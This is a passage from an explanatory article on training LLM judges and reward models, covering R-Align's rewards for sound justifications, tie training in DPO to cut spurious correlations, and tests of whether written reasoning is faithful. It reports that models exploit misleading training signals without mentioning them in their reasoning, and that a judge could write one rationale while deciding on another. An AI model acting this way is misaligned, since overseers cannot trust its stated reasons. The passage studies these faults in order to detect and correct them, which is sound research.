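Two judges can differ in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the justifications were responsible. Lai and colleagues also studied a handful of judges, including some they had trained themselves. The share of comparisons in which both the verdict and the justification were right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the performance of the resulting models. The share with the right verdict, regardless of justification, correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

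Gemini-3-Pro, a language model, assessed whether each justification was sound by identifying the decisive reason in a reference judgment and checking whether the judge's justification named it. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro combined comments from several people into the reference. For the other two sets, it wrote the reference itself, given only which response was supposed to win. When people repeated the check on 53 HelpSteer3 cases, Gemini-3-Pro's decisions matched theirs well, with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1.

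The check also rejects justifications that are vague or miss the main point, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of right verdicts depended on an irrelevant feature like bullet points.

### Scoring the justification

Training usually rewards such a judge only for its verdict. R-Align gives a reward of 1 when the verdict is right and the justification matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. A cheaper model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks the justifications during training. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-14B. The last column shows the average score on eight tests for a Qwen3-8B model trained with each judge. The Qwen3-8B model scored 53.9 before this training.

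| What the judge's training rewarded | Unsound, HelpSteer3 | Unsound, RewardBench2 | Unsound, PPE-Preference | Score of the model trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% | 59.1 |
| verdict | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 59.4 |
| verdict and justification | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 61.7 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the verdicts slightly more accurate but the justifications worse. Rewarding the justification as well improved both. The resulting models benefited unevenly. With a smaller judge trained the same way, the average score rose, but the score on one test of following instructions fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

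People contributed preferences and written comments to the HelpSteer3 part of the training data. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference justifications for the rest, so the judge mostly learned to give the reasons another model would give. Lai and colleagues say that detailed human comments would be ideal but are scarce.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that judges with similar accuracy can reason very differently. Rewarding agreement with human reasons as well as accuracy raised that agreement from 25% to 37%. But rewarding both accuracy and reasoning doesn't always work. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that take images and text, using a reward that required a correct answer supported by consistent reasoning. The models learned shortcuts instead of learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning.

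### Training on pairs marked as equal

Scoring justifications requires a reference for each one. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that needs no written justifications. It adds ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in something incidental.

They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response's reward as a measure of how much more likely training has made it. If *m* is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

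ordinary loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

An incidental feature can gain weight because preferred responses have more of it on average, or because it varies together with a relevant feature. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the weight usually remains even with unlimited comparisons. There are exceptions; for example, enough varied comparisons would remove the weight if choices followed the standard preference formula exactly and the model had every relevant feature. But in one of their experiments, a neural network's accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the number of comparisons grew from 2,000 to 128,000.

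A tie enters the training data as an ordinary comparison, with the winner chosen at random. Its average loss is

tie loss = −½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

Suppose two hotel descriptions differ only in the size of the lobby, and the model gives the one with the larger lobby a reward 2 points higher. If the coin toss favours the larger lobby, the loss is 0.13. If it favours the smaller one, the loss is 2.13, so the average is 1.13. With no difference in reward, the loss is 0.69 either way, which is the lowest possible average. Training therefore reduces the weight on lobby size. The weight on price doesn't change, because both hotels cost the same.

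For the delivery robot, the two tied states would differ only in whether the van is there, and the person would mark them as equally good. This gives w_v = 0, as feature-level feedback did, but the person doesn't have to name the van.

A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026), addressed which ties to use. The slope of the tie loss is ½ × tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the two rewards. The slope is 0.38 when the rewards differ by 2 points and 0.05 when they differ by 0.2, and a tie that the model already scores as equal has no effect on training. The method therefore trains a model on ordinary comparisons, picks the ties that this model scores most unequally, and trains a new model on the comparisons and the selected ties.

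The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with two tasks. In the first, which hotel was better depended on price, distance and star rating, but better hotels also tended to have newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff. In one tie, both options were the same $101 hotel, but the building's age changed from 19 to 41 years, the number of staff from 130 to 46, and five other incidental details also changed. In the second task, the safe response to a request usually contained more blue diamond emojis than the unsafe one, and the two options in a tie were the safe response with and without the emojis.

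| Added to 5,000 comparisons | Hotels, correlation reversed | Hotels, correlation removed | Emojis, correlation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30.5% | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| 500 random ties | 74.6% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| 500 selected ties | 92.1% | 92.9% | 81.3% |

The test with the correlation removed is a useful check, because a model that had learned to prefer small lobbies would also do well with the correlation reversed. With selected ties, the two hotel scores are almost equal, which suggests that the incidental details have little effect on the model's choices. In the emoji task, the correction with all 2,000 available ties lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 96.1% to 92.6%.

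Correcting an already trained model worked less well than training a new one. With all 2,000 ties, a new hotel model reached 95.3% accuracy when the correlation was reversed, while one that continued from the earlier training reached 80.2%. The continued model was more accurate than before, but it also responded slightly more strongly to the incidental details.

A program made the ties in these experiments by changing details that the researchers already knew to be irrelevant. In *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, the researchers suggest that human or AI annotators could instead mark two responses as about equally good. They believe that some companies already collect such judgments and then discard them. These ties could reduce the weight a model gives to features nobody had thought of, as long as the responses differed in them.

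The method relies on people recognising real ties. If a hurried annotator marks two equally polished answers as tied when one of them is false, the tie reduces the weight on truth. In reply to a similar objection, the researchers agree that the method can't do better than the best judgement available.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) discusses a variant that always labels such pairs in the same direction to cancel a known bias in the ordinary comparisons. Random labels leave that bias in place but are safer when its size is uncertain.

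### What written reasoning reveals

Written reasoning has some advantages over the methods for inspecting other agents. T-ARTUE's weights and the Pong agent's decision tree require a list of named features, but a judge can mention bullet points in its justification even if nobody listed them as a feature. Reasoning can also help distinguish a lost skill from a changed goal, as the juice-box answer does.

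But written reasoning is more output from the same model, unlike a decision tree, which is the rule the agent follows. The juice-box reasoning doesn't mention position. A reader could tell from the mismatch between the reasoning and the answer that something other than the arithmetic had determined the letter, but would need to see more answers to work out what. If a mistake in the reasoning had led to A, there would have been no mismatch to notice.

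*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three conditions that reasoning must meet to reflect how a model reached its answer. The reasoning must contain enough to determine the answer, include everything in the question that influenced the answer, and actually affect the answer. The juice-box reasoning fails the second condition because it omits the answer's position, and probably the third, since the model chose A regardless of its calculation.

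Training doesn't necessarily make such omissions rarer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that when training on outcomes makes a model exploit a misleading signal more often, the model doesn't become more likely to mention it. Jia and colleagues tried to change this by training models with methods that limit what they learn through direct links from the question to the answer, so that more of the learning has to go through the reasoning. One task included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. The methods, which required no human feedback, made the use of shortcuts more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

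Under R-Align, a judge could still learn to write about sympathy while deciding on the basis of bullet points. Models trained with it scored better, which is some evidence against this, since they received only the verdicts. A more direct test would be to remove the bullet points from the sympathetic response and see whether the verdict changed.

A model's written reasoning is therefore useful for identifying features to suspect, but it is weak evidence that the model used the right ones. The counterfactual test is still more reliable, and it is often easier to run on language models than on other agents. Swapping two answer options takes a line of code, whereas removing a parked car from a driving scene means editing camera images.
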